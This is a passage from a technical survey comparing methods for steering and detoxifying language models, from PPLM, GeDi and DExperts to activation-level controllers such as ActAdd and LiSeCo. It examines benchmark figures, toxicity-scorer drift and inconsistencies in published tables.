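Lorandi and Belz also found that PPLM took 37.4 seconds per text for sentiment, while GeDi took 2.8. GeDi's limit was 100 tokens and PPLM's was apparently 50, so if the texts reached those limits, PPLM took about 26 times as long per token, close to the factor of 30 that *GeDi* reported. Prompting Llama 2 took 1.9 seconds, but on a more powerful graphics card. PPLM needed only 1.5 GB of memory, compared with 9.4 GB for GeDi, 14.4 GB for CTRL and 138 GB for Llama 2.

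The list of PPLM settings probably swaps the entries for sentiment and topic. It gives three updates per token for sentiment and ten for topic, the reverse of what Dathathri and colleagues used. But topic took only 11.7 seconds per text, about a third of the time for sentiment, so the experiments probably used the right numbers.

When a request combined sentiment and topic, Prior CTG satisfied both in 53.9% of texts, PPLM in 51.9% and Llama 2 in 48.4%. Many papers instead report the average of the two separate scores. For Prior CTG that average would be 75.2%, even though nearly half of its texts missed the sentiment, the topic or both. Adding a second attribute sometimes lowered the score for the first. Prior CTG's topic score fell from 84% to 65%, and PPLM's sentiment score fell from 74% to 60%. But PPLM's topic score rose from 72% to 87%, and Llama 2's stayed at about 56%.

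### Exact words, rhymes and sentence structure

A request for particular words is stricter than a request for a topic, and a program can check for the words without a classifier. Lorandi and Belz asked four systems to include four given words, such as "meteor", "planet", "satellite" and "astronaut".

| System | At least one word | All four words |
|---|---|---|
| C BART | 100% | 100% |
| BOLT | 99.0% | 26.7% |
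| Llama 2, instruction only | 89.8% | 27.6% |
| Falcon, instruction only | 63.6% | 28.8% |

C BART succeeds because it starts with the keywords already in the text and inserts or replaces words around them, rather than writing from left to right. BOLT, the only one of the four that uses GPT-2, has to fit each keyword in as it writes. It also took almost five minutes per text, so Lorandi and Belz ran it on only the 35 openings from PPLM's paper. C BART and BOLT had the lowest SLOR scores of the four, 9.7 and 9.1, compared with 13.2 for Llama 2, so including the keywords may have made their sentences less natural.

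Yang and Klein tested control of poetic form by giving each method the first line of the final couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and having it write the second. The new line had to have ten syllables with the stress on every second one, rhyme with the first line, and end a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases, a fine-tuned GPT-2 in 21%, and PPLM and plain GPT-2 in none. Shakespeare's own lines passed only 45% of the time, because the checker uses modern pronunciation and a narrow definition of rhyme. FUDGE's lines were less fluent than plain GPT-2's, with a perplexity of 71 compared with 44.

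Yang and Klein point out that a system that rules out every word that would break the metre or rhyme could reach 100%. This approach works only for rules a program can check word by word, which excludes topic and tone.

*Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (Li, Thickstun and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of exact requests. The paper's own model, Diffusion-LM, starts with random vectors for a whole sentence and gradually turns them into words over 200 steps. At each step, gradients from a classifier push all the vectors towards the request. This resembles PPLM's gradient search, but Diffusion-LM can still change the beginning of a sentence after settling the end.

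The sentences were short descriptions of restaurants. One task was to mention a given fact, such as that the restaurant serves Japanese food. The others were to match a sequence of parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), match a full grammatical structure, put a particular kind of phrase at a given position, and write a given number of words, give or take two. PPLM and FUDGE steered a model that Li and colleagues had trained from scratch on this kind of text, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The fine-tuned GPT-2 was trained separately for each task.

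| Method | Fact | Parts of speech | Full structure | Phrase position | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 9.9 | – | – | – | – |
| FUDGE | 69.9 | 27.0 | 17.9 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, sampling | 72.5 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 26.3 | 98.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, beam search | 89.9 | 93.0 | 76.4 | 54.4 | 100.0 |
| Diffusion-LM | 81.2 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 99.9 |

The scores are success rates in percent, except for full structure, where they measure overlap with the requested structure from 0 to 100. Beam search keeps several promising versions of a sentence at each step instead of sampling a single one.

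PPLM could attempt only the first task because its classifier works on an average that doesn't record word positions. Even on that task, only about a tenth of its sentences mentioned the fact. Li and colleagues suggest that PPLM suits broad attributes better than precise ones.

FUDGE did well at mentioning a fact but poorly at matching parts of speech or structure. If the third word should be a verb and FUDGE has written a noun, the finished sentence can no longer match, so the classifier gives every continuation a low probability and provides almost no guidance for the rest of the sentence. FUDGE's trouble with length is more surprising because it succeeded with couplets, which also depend on length. Two of the couplet classifiers received the number of syllables left as an input, which probably made the prediction much easier.

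Fine-tuning did well on most of the single tasks but badly when Li and colleagues combined two requests by multiplying the probabilities from two fine-tuned models. When the text had to match both a fact and a sequence of parts of speech, the combined models scored 29.4 on the fact and 10.5 on the parts of speech. FUDGE kept most of its single-task performance, scoring 64.5 and 24.1, and Diffusion-LM scored 63.7 and 69.1. Diffusion-LM was also 60 times faster than PPLM and only 1.5 times slower than FUDGE, but without steering it predicted text less well than an ordinary language model trained on the same data.

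## Comparisons on toxicity

Toxicity tests measure how often a method fails to prevent toxic text. Such text is rare, so researchers have to sample many continuations of each opening. Nobody can read millions of possibly abusive passages, so a program scores them. Most published results for the GPT-2 baselines use openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scores from Perspective API.

### RealToxicityPrompts

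*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, a quarter of them from each of four ranges of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about 12 tokens long on average, is the prompt. About 22,000 prompts score as toxic on their own and 77,000 don't. Later papers mostly use the non-toxic prompts, because they show how a user can get toxic text without inviting it.

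Perspective API gives each text a score from 0 to 1, which Gehman and colleagues interpret as the probability that the text is toxic. It defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion. A text counts as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 passages themselves, they agreed with the API 80% of the time.

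For each prompt, the model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $i$ of prompt $j$, and there are $N$ prompts, the two standard measures are:

$$\text{average maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_i s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\,\big|\{\,j:\max_i s_{ij}\ge 0.5\,\}\big|$$

For example, if the most toxic continuations of two prompts score 0.2 and 0.7, respectively, the average maximum toxicity is 0.45 and the toxicity probability is 50%.

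Both measures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they make a model seem much more toxic than its typical continuation is. On non-toxic prompts, the smallest GPT-2 has a toxicity probability of 48%. If all continuations carried the same risk, a risk of 2.6% each would produce that figure. The measures magnify scoring errors in the same way. A scorer that wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in a hundred would produce a toxicity probability of 22% even if every continuation were harmless.

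Some of the abuse presumably comes from the training data, since Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in WebText score as toxic. But switching CTRL from its code for general web text to its Wikipedia code helps surprisingly little, lowering the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 50% to 44%. The wording of the prompt apparently affects toxicity more than the code before it does.

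### Control tokens, word bans and further training

Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic.

| Method | Average maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.51 | 48% | 88% |
| Toxicity control tokens | 0.49 | 44% | 84% |
| Word ban | 0.48 | 43% | 81% |
| Vocabulary shift | 0.46 | 39% | 80% |
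| DAPT on non-toxic text | 0.37 | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 0.32 | 17% | 49% |

To test control tokens, the researchers put a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker before each document in a random sample, trained GPT-2 further on them, and put the non-toxic marker before every prompt. This barely helped. If the sample was representative of web text, only about 2% of its documents had the toxic marker, so the non-toxic marker would have given the model almost no information. The quality tokens that Korbak and colleagues used from the start of training worked much better.

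The word ban sets the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero. It reduces toxicity only a little, since text can be threatening or insulting without containing a listed word. Vocabulary shift is a softer version that learns how strongly each token is associated with toxicity and raises the logits of harmless tokens.

DAPT, which here means further training on about 150,000 non-toxic documents, worked much better than these three methods. Training GPT-2 on toxic documents instead raised its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts to 77%. Both results suggest that the choice of training text strongly influences toxicity.

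No method prevented all toxic text. Even after DAPT, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for nearly a quarter of the non-toxic prompts. For 327 prompts, every model and method produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9 or more. Some of these prompts look innocent but end with an opening quotation mark or the start of a phrase such as "full of". When Gehman and colleagues counted only the five models without detoxification, 1,225 prompts met the same criterion. Schick and colleagues used these prompts to test self-debiasing.

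### The DExperts comparison

Liu and colleagues compared the main baselines on GPT-2 Large, using 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the same set. GPT-2 XL computed the perplexities.

| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| Non-toxic expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 |
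| DAPT | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity the most, and its text was about as fluent as DAPT's. GeDi came fairly close on toxicity but more than doubled the perplexity. Human judges, who compared continuations of 120 of the prompts, also preferred DExperts to the earlier methods.

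The expert was trained only on harmless comments, yet text generated directly from it was almost as toxic as GPT-2's, so most of the reduction depends on the anti-expert. Using the same expert and anti-expert with Ada, a GPT-3 model, lowered its average maximum toxicity from 0.525 to 0.293.

DAPT had a small advantage in this test because Liu and colleagues used Perspective API to choose its training documents, the least toxic 2% of OpenWebText. DExperts instead learned from comments that people had labelled.

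### Why PPLM's early results did not carry over

PPLM barely reduced toxicity in this comparison, although its first results had been much better. Dathathri and colleagues had tested it on adversarial triggers, strings that an earlier team had optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text. PPLM cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%.

Their results for ordinary prefixes were much weaker. The share of toxic passages fell from 10% to 6% with the prefix "Asians" and from 12% to 4% with "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% with "Blacks". All six percentages are even, which would fit a sample of 50 passages per prefix. If so, the rise for "Blacks" is a difference of one passage.

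The triggers were probably an easy test for PPLM. Each string was tuned to have a particular effect on the unmodified model, so even a modest change to the cache may disrupt that effect. Toxic continuations of ordinary prompts don't depend on such tuning. GPT-2 produces them because similar text on the web sometimes continues that way.

PPLM also did well in Gehman and colleagues' test, where it had the lowest toxicity of all the methods. But it was so slow (14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2) that they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25. The worst of 10 continuations is usually less toxic than the worst of 25. If all continuations carried the same risk, GPT-2's own toxicity probability would fall from 48% to 23% with 10 continuations. In practice the risk varies between prompts, so GPT-2's figure for 10 continuations would be between 23% and 48%,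 and PPLM's 17% is still an improvement, though possibly a small one.

Liu and colleagues found almost no improvement, which sampling more continuations doesn't fully explain. Chance is an unlikely explanation. If scores varied between prompts about as much as in Gehman and colleagues' data, the standard error for 1,000 prompts would be about 0.007, far too small to hide a large reduction.

The change of model is a more plausible cause, because settings that suited GPT-2 medium may not suit GPT-2 Large. However, the updates did change the text, since perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.6, but they didn't make it less toxic. PPLM's toxicity settings also omit reranking, which had contributed much of its success with sentiment and clickbait.

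### A table with two different scorers

Later papers often copy these results instead of running the methods again, which can be misleading. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists an average maximum toxicity of 0.385 for unmodified GPT-2 Large, 0.520 for PPLM and 0.428 for DAPT. A reader would conclude that PPLM makes GPT-2 about a third more toxic and that DAPT's training on clean text also makes it more toxic.

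Most of the rows also appear in an earlier paper from the same group, *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025). According to its appendix, the figures for PPLM, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts come from Liu and colleagues (2021), and those for PPO and Quark come from Lu and colleagues (2022). Weng and colleagues ran only their own method and DPO, another training method.

The appendix doesn't show where the GPT-2 row came from, but it is almost certainly new. Unmodified GPT-2 Large scored 0.386 in another of the paper's experiments, which used 7,500 prompts. GPT-2's perplexity in the main table is 25.6, nearly the same as the 25.5 that Liu and colleagues reported. The two teams' GPT-2 texts were therefore probably very similar, and the toxicity scorer had probably changed.

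PPLM lowers average maximum toxicity by 1%, DAPT by 19%, GeDi by 31% and DExperts by 40%, each compared with the baseline from its own paper.

Copying has caused other problems in these papers. FUDGE has a lower average maximum toxicity than DExperts (0.302 against 0.314) but nearly three times the toxicity probability (37.1% against 12.8%). No other row has such a mismatch, so one of FUDGE's figures may be wrong. Weng and colleagues state that PPLM takes 40 times as long as GPT-2 and attribute this figure to Liu and colleagues, whose timings give a factor of 270. Yidou-Weng and colleagues call GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.254 "average toxicity" in one place and "maximum toxicity" in another.

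### How Perspective API changed

Jigsaw retrains Perspective API from time to time, often without an announcement, and users can't go back to an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the same texts. The number of prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that counted as toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 in 2020 to 11,676 in February 2023.

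Many of the old scores were plainly wrong. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about an Indonesian football club called Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The newer version also rated 232 prompts as toxic that the older version had not, including several with obvious swearwords.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the published continuations from several detoxification methods. The newest was UDDIA, which uses PPLM's toxicity classifier and chooses which layers' activations to change. Its paper had come out only a few months earlier, yet the average maximum toxicity of the same text fell 29%, from 0.332 to 0.236. The gap between the two GPT-2 figures, 0.527 and 0.385, is 27%, so a change in the scorer could explain it.

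Most of the baselines in Liu and colleagues' comparison kept their relative positions after rescoring, which is good evidence that its main conclusions still hold. But DAPT came out less toxic relative to the others than before, and UDDIA came out more toxic. Because the scores did not all fall by the same proportion, correcting old scores with the percentage reductions above only approximates rescoring the texts.

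Researchers also use the scores to decide which prompts are toxic. If they rescore the continuations but not the prompts, the "toxic" group still contains thousands of sentences like the one about arthropods. This makes models look safer than they would if the same version had scored both.

The problem also affected HELM, a public benchmark which had scored each of 37 language models when it was added. HELM was only about six months old when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models, yet 24 changed rank on the main toxicity measure. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

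Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their generated texts and the date of scoring, and that anyone making a comparison rescore all the texts together. *Goodtriever* (2023), which introduced a retrieval-based detoxification method, rescored the published continuations of DAPT, GeDi and PPLM, and reran DExperts. Neither of the two recent papers with the 0.385 baseline did the same.

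### PPO, Quark and DPO

The copied table also contains the best results for methods that train GPT-2 with rewards or preferences. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains a model on pairs of texts to favour the better one, without the separate reward model that PPO uses. The results for PPO and Quark date from 2022, and Perspective API may have changed before or after Lu and colleagues scored them. How much PPO and Quark improve on GPT-2 depends on which GPT-2 baseline is right.

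| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Reduction if GPT-2 scores 0.527 | Reduction if GPT-2 scores 0.385 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 59% | 43% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 63% | 49% |
| DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | – | 53% |
| TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | – | 51% |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | – | 58% |

PPO and Quark both reduce toxicity more than DPO with the older baseline but less with the newer one, so the table doesn't show how the three training methods rank. All three still seem to reduce toxicity at least as much as DExperts, which reduced it by 40%.

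Weng and colleagues struck out the perplexities of PPO (14.3), Quark (12.5) and FUDGE (13.0), which are about half that of plain GPT-2, and took them as signs of repetitive text. That reading is doubtful, because Quark's Dist-2 is 0.80, compared with 0.87 for GPT-2, and its Dist-3 of 0.84 is the same as that of DExperts. All three perplexities come from other papers, and a difference in how those papers computed perplexity would explain the low values at least as well.

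The evidence that DPO makes the output less varied is better, because Weng and colleagues ran DPO themselves. Its Dist-2 was 0.76. The entropy of its continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, was 39.5, compared with 52.1 for GPT-2 and 52.5 for TRACE.

TRACE reweights next-token probabilities using a forecast of the finished text, as FUDGE does, but it computes the forecast differently. Its classifier gives every token $x_i$ a weight $v(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights:

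$$p(a\mid x)=\prod_i v(x_i)$$

If "friend" has a weight of 1 and "idiot" 0.2, any text containing "idiot" scores at most 0.2. TRACE looks ahead with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler language model that moves between 4,096 hidden states as it generates tokens. Weng and colleagues trained it on ten million samples of GPT-2 Large's text. The classifier and the hidden Markov model are simple enough that TRACE can calculate the classifier's average score over every possible continuation exactly, instead of training a network to estimate it. This adds only about 10% to the generation time.

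TRACE's classifier ignores word order and matches Perspective API's scores far less well than a neural network does. Weng and colleagues conclude that accurate foresight can make up for a weak classifier. That may be right, but TRACE also had an advantage in its training data. Its classifier learned from Perspective API's scores of GPT-2 Large's continuations of a separate set of RealToxicityPrompts prompts. Quark had the same kind of advantage, while GeDi and DExperts learned from online comments.

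Yidou-Weng and colleagues improved TRACE by using GPT-2's internal vectors to choose the starting state of the hidden Markov model. Average maximum toxicity fell slightly, from 0.163 to 0.152, at almost the same perplexity. In a separate test with continuations of 1,000 tokens, this version reduced toxicity probability from 22.6% to 0.6%.

### Effects on text by and about minority groups

Toxicity scorers tend to rely on individual words, and they overestimate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority identity. Gehman and colleagues give the example "I'm a gay man". The same research found that scorers also overestimate the toxicity of text in African American English. A model can therefore improve its score on the standard toxicity measures by avoiding both kinds of text altogether.

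Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering training data with Perspective API could remove text by African American authors and make the model worse for people who write that way. DAPT is especially prone to this because it keeps only the documents with the lowest scores. Suppose it keeps 2% of harmless documents in general, but only 0.5% of harmless documents that mention gay people, because the scorer rates them slightly higher. The training text would then contain a quarter of the usual share of such documents, although none of those left out was abusive. DExperts, which reweights word probabilities, has a similar weakness. If a word is more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones, DExperts lowers its probability, even in sentences where it is an ordinary description.

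Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found this harm in practice in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Detoxification hurt language models' performance more on African American English and text that mentions minority groups than on other text. They traced this to misleading correlations in the toxicity data, where harmless identity terms often appear in comments labelled toxic. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. Below a certain level, a lower score may therefore mean fewer false alarms rather than less abuse.

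Better scorers could reduce the harm. Many prompts that Perspective API stopped flagging between 2020 and 2023 contain words such as "black" and "white", so a model trained with the newer scores might lose less of the harmless text. Developers could also use a small set of examples that people have checked. About 650 comments were enough for DExperts, so a developer could read them all and remove those that merely mention a group. But human labels have biases too, since people's identities influence what they see as hateful. Average maximum toxicity can't show whether either approach works, because it doesn't measure how well the model writes harmless text about the groups concerned.

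## How activation-level controllers compare with these baselines

PPLM steers GPT-2 by changing its activations, but the gradient search makes it dozens or even hundreds of times slower than plain GPT-2. Later activation-level controllers avoid that search. Some add a vector that the developer computes in advance, and others calculate the change with a short formula while the model runs.

Most tests of activation-level controllers use newer models than GPT-2. None of the papers discussed below tests its controller against PPLM, GeDi or DExperts on the same GPT-2 model, so the evidence about how they compare is mostly indirect.

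### ActAdd: subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, introduced ActAdd, short for Activation Addition. It needs two short prompts, one with the wanted property and one without it, such as "Love" and "Hate". ActAdd changes the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The method has four steps:

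1. Pad the shorter prompt with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual vectors that enter layer $l$.
3. Subtract the second prompt's vectors from the first's, and multiply the result by a coefficient $c$.
4. Run the model on the user's text and add the result to the vectors of the first few tokens as they enter layer $l$.

With $h_+$ and $h_-$ for the two prompts' vectors and $h$ for the user's, the change is:

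$$h_{\text{new}}=h+c\,(h_+-h_-)$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with (5, 3) for "Love" and (1, 3) for "Hate". The difference is (4, 0), so ActAdd with $c=2$ adds (8, 0). The second number cancels because both prompts share it. Subtracting "Hate" can be essential. With the opening "I hate you because", adding "Love" minus "Hate" made GPT-2 XL's continuation affectionate, while adding "Love" minus a space still produced insults.

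ActAdd alters the vectors of the first few tokens at layer $l$, not those of the tokens that GPT-2 generates. The generated text changes because the layers after $l$ compute the first few tokens' keys and values from the altered vectors. ActAdd therefore influences later text through the key-value cache, as PPLM does, but it computes the change only once.

### The wedding test

In the main test on GPT-2 XL, Turner and colleagues used "weddings" as the first prompt and a space as the second, with $c=1$. The model continued "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens. About 2% of continuations contained a wedding-related word without ActAdd, compared with over 90% with ActAdd at layer 6, the most effective layer. The vector already worked at the first layer and became less effective after layer 6.

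This is a large effect, but the test is easy. It uses a single opening, and one word such as "bride" is enough for success. With single-word vectors for other topics, relevance as judged by GPT-3.5 rose by only 5–20%, and art was an exception even to that, so the wedding result clearly isn't typical of ActAdd. On a smaller GPT-2, PPLM's cache updates raised the share of passages that human judges found on-topic from 11% to 47%. This doesn't show that PPLM is better, because the judges, topics and sampling all differ.

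Turner and colleagues checked fluency by measuring how well the steered model predicted existing web text, not by evaluating the wedding continuations. Half of the text came from documents with wedding-related words. With the vector added at layer 16, perplexity fell by 12.5% on wedding-related sentences and by 0.6% on the others. The vector had almost no effect on GPT-2 XL's answers to about 30,000 factual questions.

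These are good tests of side effects, but they are weak evidence of whether the steered model writes well. Plain GPT-2, for example, predicts human text reasonably well but still repeats itself when it generates text. The sampling settings penalised repeated tokens, which would hide some repetition, but one published sample still ends with "it's like it's like". In another, with $c=100$, the grammar breaks down. Turner and colleagues usually searched for $c$ between 3 and 20 and $l$ between 6 and 24, and report that good settings tend to carry over from one use to another.

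### ActAdd and PREADD on OPT

For toxicity and sentiment, Turner and colleagues switched from GPT-2 to OPT-6.7B and Llama-3-8B. They ran ActAdd themselves but copied the results for prompting and PREADD from Pei and colleagues. The two teams used different sampling settings, so their results for unsteered OPT differ. Measuring each method against its own team's unsteered result changes how the methods compare.

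| Method, on OPT-6.7B | Toxicity | Same team's unsteered OPT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | 0.200 | 0.152 | +32% |
| PREADD | 0.134 | 0.152 | −12% |
| PREADD, better version | 0.122 | 0.152 | −20% |
| ActAdd | 0.112 | 0.134 | −16% |

ActAdd has the lowest toxicity score, but the better version of PREADD reduces toxicity the most. The prompt in this comparison is also the negative one that made OPT more toxic, so beating it doesn't show that ActAdd is better than a well-chosen prompt.

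The sentiment comparison also mixes models. On OPT, ActAdd raised the share of positive reviews continued negatively from 18% to 43%, and the share of negative reviews continued positively from 45% to 56%. PREADD raised the same shares from 17% to 63% and from 14% to 62%. Turner and colleagues claim the best result for turning negative text positive, but their 67% comes from ActAdd on Llama-3, while PREADD ran on OPT.

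They also state that PREADD makes perplexity about seven times worse and ActAdd only 1.5 to 3 times worse. They got the factor of seven by dividing PREADD's perplexity of about 68, from Pei and colleagues' test, by the unsteered perplexity of about 9 in their own test. Unsteered OPT had a perplexity of about 50 in Pei and colleagues' test, so PREADD raised it by a factor of about 1.4. ActAdd raised it by a factor of 2.2 to 2.7 on OPT. The two teams also used different scoring models, so even these ratios are rough, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that ActAdd is more fluent.

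### LiSeCo: the smallest change that satisfies a probe

ActAdd adds the same vector whether or not the text already has the attribute. LiSeCo, by Cheng and Amo Alonso, first checks whether a change is needed. The check is a linear probe, a small classifier that estimates the attribute from the activation $x$ at one layer:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W^\top x)$$

$W$ is a vector of learned weights, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The user chooses an allowed range for this number, from $\alpha_{\min}$ to $\alpha_{\max}$. For toxicity, the range might be 0 to 0.1. LiSeCo then adds the vector $\theta$:

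$$\theta=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^{-1}(\alpha_{\max})-W^\top x}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W & \text{if } f(x)>\alpha_{\max}\\[2ex]\dfrac{\sigma^{-1}(\alpha_{\min})-W^\top x}{\lVert W\rVert^2}\,W & \text{if } f(x)<\alpha_{\min}\\[2ex]0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For an activation of (0.4, 0.2) and a probe with weights (3, 4), the weighted sum is 2, which gives a score of 0.88. If the maximum score is 0.5, the formula gives $\theta=(-0.24,-0.32)$, since $\sigma^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\lVert W\rVert^2=25$. Adding $\theta$ gives a new activation of (0.16, −0.12), with a weighted sum of 0 and a score of 0.5. This $\theta$ is the shortest vector that lowers the score to 0.5, because all points with that score lie on a line perpendicular to $W$, and $\theta$ is parallel to $W$, so it takes the shortest path to that line.

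Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the toxicity and sentiment probes on 24,000 texts each, which took about two minutes per layer. They then applied the formula at every layer after the eighth. It acts on each new token's activation as the model generates, whereas ActAdd changes only the start of the text.

### Why the guarantee stops at the activations

LiSeCo's guarantee covers only the probe's score, and the probe can be wrong. On held-out examples, the probes were right about 90% of the time for toxicity and 80% for sentiment.

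Even an accurate probe may rely on a part of the activation that has little influence on the output. Suppose two numbers in the activation both rise when text is toxic, but the probe uses the first while later layers use the second to choose words. LiSeCo would then reduce the probe's toxicity score by lowering the first number, but the model could still write the same insult.

In the experiments, stricter settings reliably produced less toxic and less negative text, but even the strictest didn't completely remove toxicity or negativity. Cheng and Amo Alonso take this as a sign that being able to detect an attribute with a linear probe doesn't always make it possible to control that attribute exactly.

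In a test of switching from English to Spanish, control sometimes failed on unfamiliar text. A language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish on sentences like those in the training data, but only 0.29 on computer code. On unfamiliar text, Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probe had learned only to distinguish English from Spanish, so it plausibly gave other Romance languages an acceptable score. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B averaged 0.89 and 0.93 on code.

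The experiments used only these three models, so there are no results for GPT-2. Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with prompting and with two other activation methods, ActAdd and Linear-AcT. LiSeCo reduced negative sentiment about as well as Linear-AcT and better than ActAdd and prompting, with perplexity close to that of the unsteered model. However, they tested prompting on the instruction-tuned versions of the models, which have different weights. The classifier that labelled the probes' training data also judged the output, which gives LiSeCo an advantage.

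The test openings may exaggerate every method's improvement over the unsteered model. The researchers chose half of them because the unsteered model had just continued them in a toxic or negative way. Some of those continuations were probably due to chance, and a second sample would have been better even without steering. This affects all the methods equally, so it shouldn't change their ranking.

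### Gradients, cost and reaction to the text

| | PPLM | ActAdd | LiSeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The key-value cache | The first few tokens' vectors at one layer | The current token's vector at many layers |
| What it needs beforehand | A word list or small classifier | Two prompts, a layer and a coefficient | Labelled texts and a trained probe per layer |
| Gradients during generation | 3–10 updates per token | None | None |
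| Reaction to the current text | A new edit for every token | None | A larger edit the further the score is from the range |
| Extra computation | About 60 forward passes per token for sentiment | Two short runs beforehand | Two vector operations per controlled layer |

PPLM and LiSeCo both use a simple classifier, but PPLM needs more computation, mainly because of where its classifier is. PPLM's sentiment classifier takes GPT-2's final output as its input, so its gradient has to pass back through the whole network. LiSeCo's probe is applied to the same activation that LiSeCo edits. The gradient of a linear probe always points along $W$, so the only unknown is how far to move the activation, and LiSeCo's formula gives that distance directly.

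On GPT-2 XL, each LiSeCo edit would take about 6,400 arithmetic operations. Editing 40 layers would add less than 0.01% to the roughly 3 billion operations per token in a forward pass. These figures are estimates based on the model's size. Cheng and Amo Alonso describe PPLM and FUDGE as slower than LiSeCo but didn't time them against it.

PPLM's sentiment updates have a fixed length, so PPLM keeps steering the text after the passage is already positive, whereas LiSeCo stops once the activation is in the allowed range. However, PPLM accounts for how its edits affect the rest of the network, while LiSeCo treats each layer separately.

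### Feedback from earlier tokens

LiSeCo considers only the current activation. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues introduced CLABS, a controller that also keeps a record of recent tokens. For each new token, CLABS decides whether to add a fixed steering vector. The developer sets a budget for how many tokens to steer, such as half.

At token $t$, CLABS measures how far the activation already points towards the attribute and subtracts this from a target. The difference is the error $e_t$. It also keeps a running average $\bar e_t$ in which recent errors count most. The probability of steering the token is:

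$$p_t=p_0+\kappa_p\,e_t+\kappa_i\,\bar e_t$$

CLABS limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose $p_0=0.3$ and both weights, $\kappa_p$ and $\kappa_i$, are 0.2. If the current error is 1 and the running average is 0.5, the probability is 0.6. If the average is −0.5, because the recent text has been well on target, the probability is 0.4. A single neutral word in a cheerful passage therefore gets less steering than the same word in a passage that has been neutral for a while.

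This is a proportional-integral controller, a standard design for thermostats and motors. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that it settles instead of oscillating, but only under a simplified linear model of how steering affects the next token. They also test CFP, which has no memory and steers the tokens that point least towards the attribute.

The experiments used the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, not GPT-2, and tried to reduce toxicity or produce fearful or sad text. Steering about half of the tokens with CLABS produced 89–92% of the emotional change from steering all of them. With the same budget of steered tokens, CLABS and CFP both did better than random selection, especially when the budget was small. The advantage of CLABS over CFP faded as the budget grew, so memory seems to matter less than choosing tokens by their activations.

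### Prompting against steering on newer models

The case for prompting rests largely on *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). In this benchmark, a model has to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model then scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which are use of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, so a method can't make up for broken text by mentioning the concept more.

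Wu and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2. For each model, they used two sets of 500 concepts and applied the steering methods at a different layer for each set. These are the averages of the two:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
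| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

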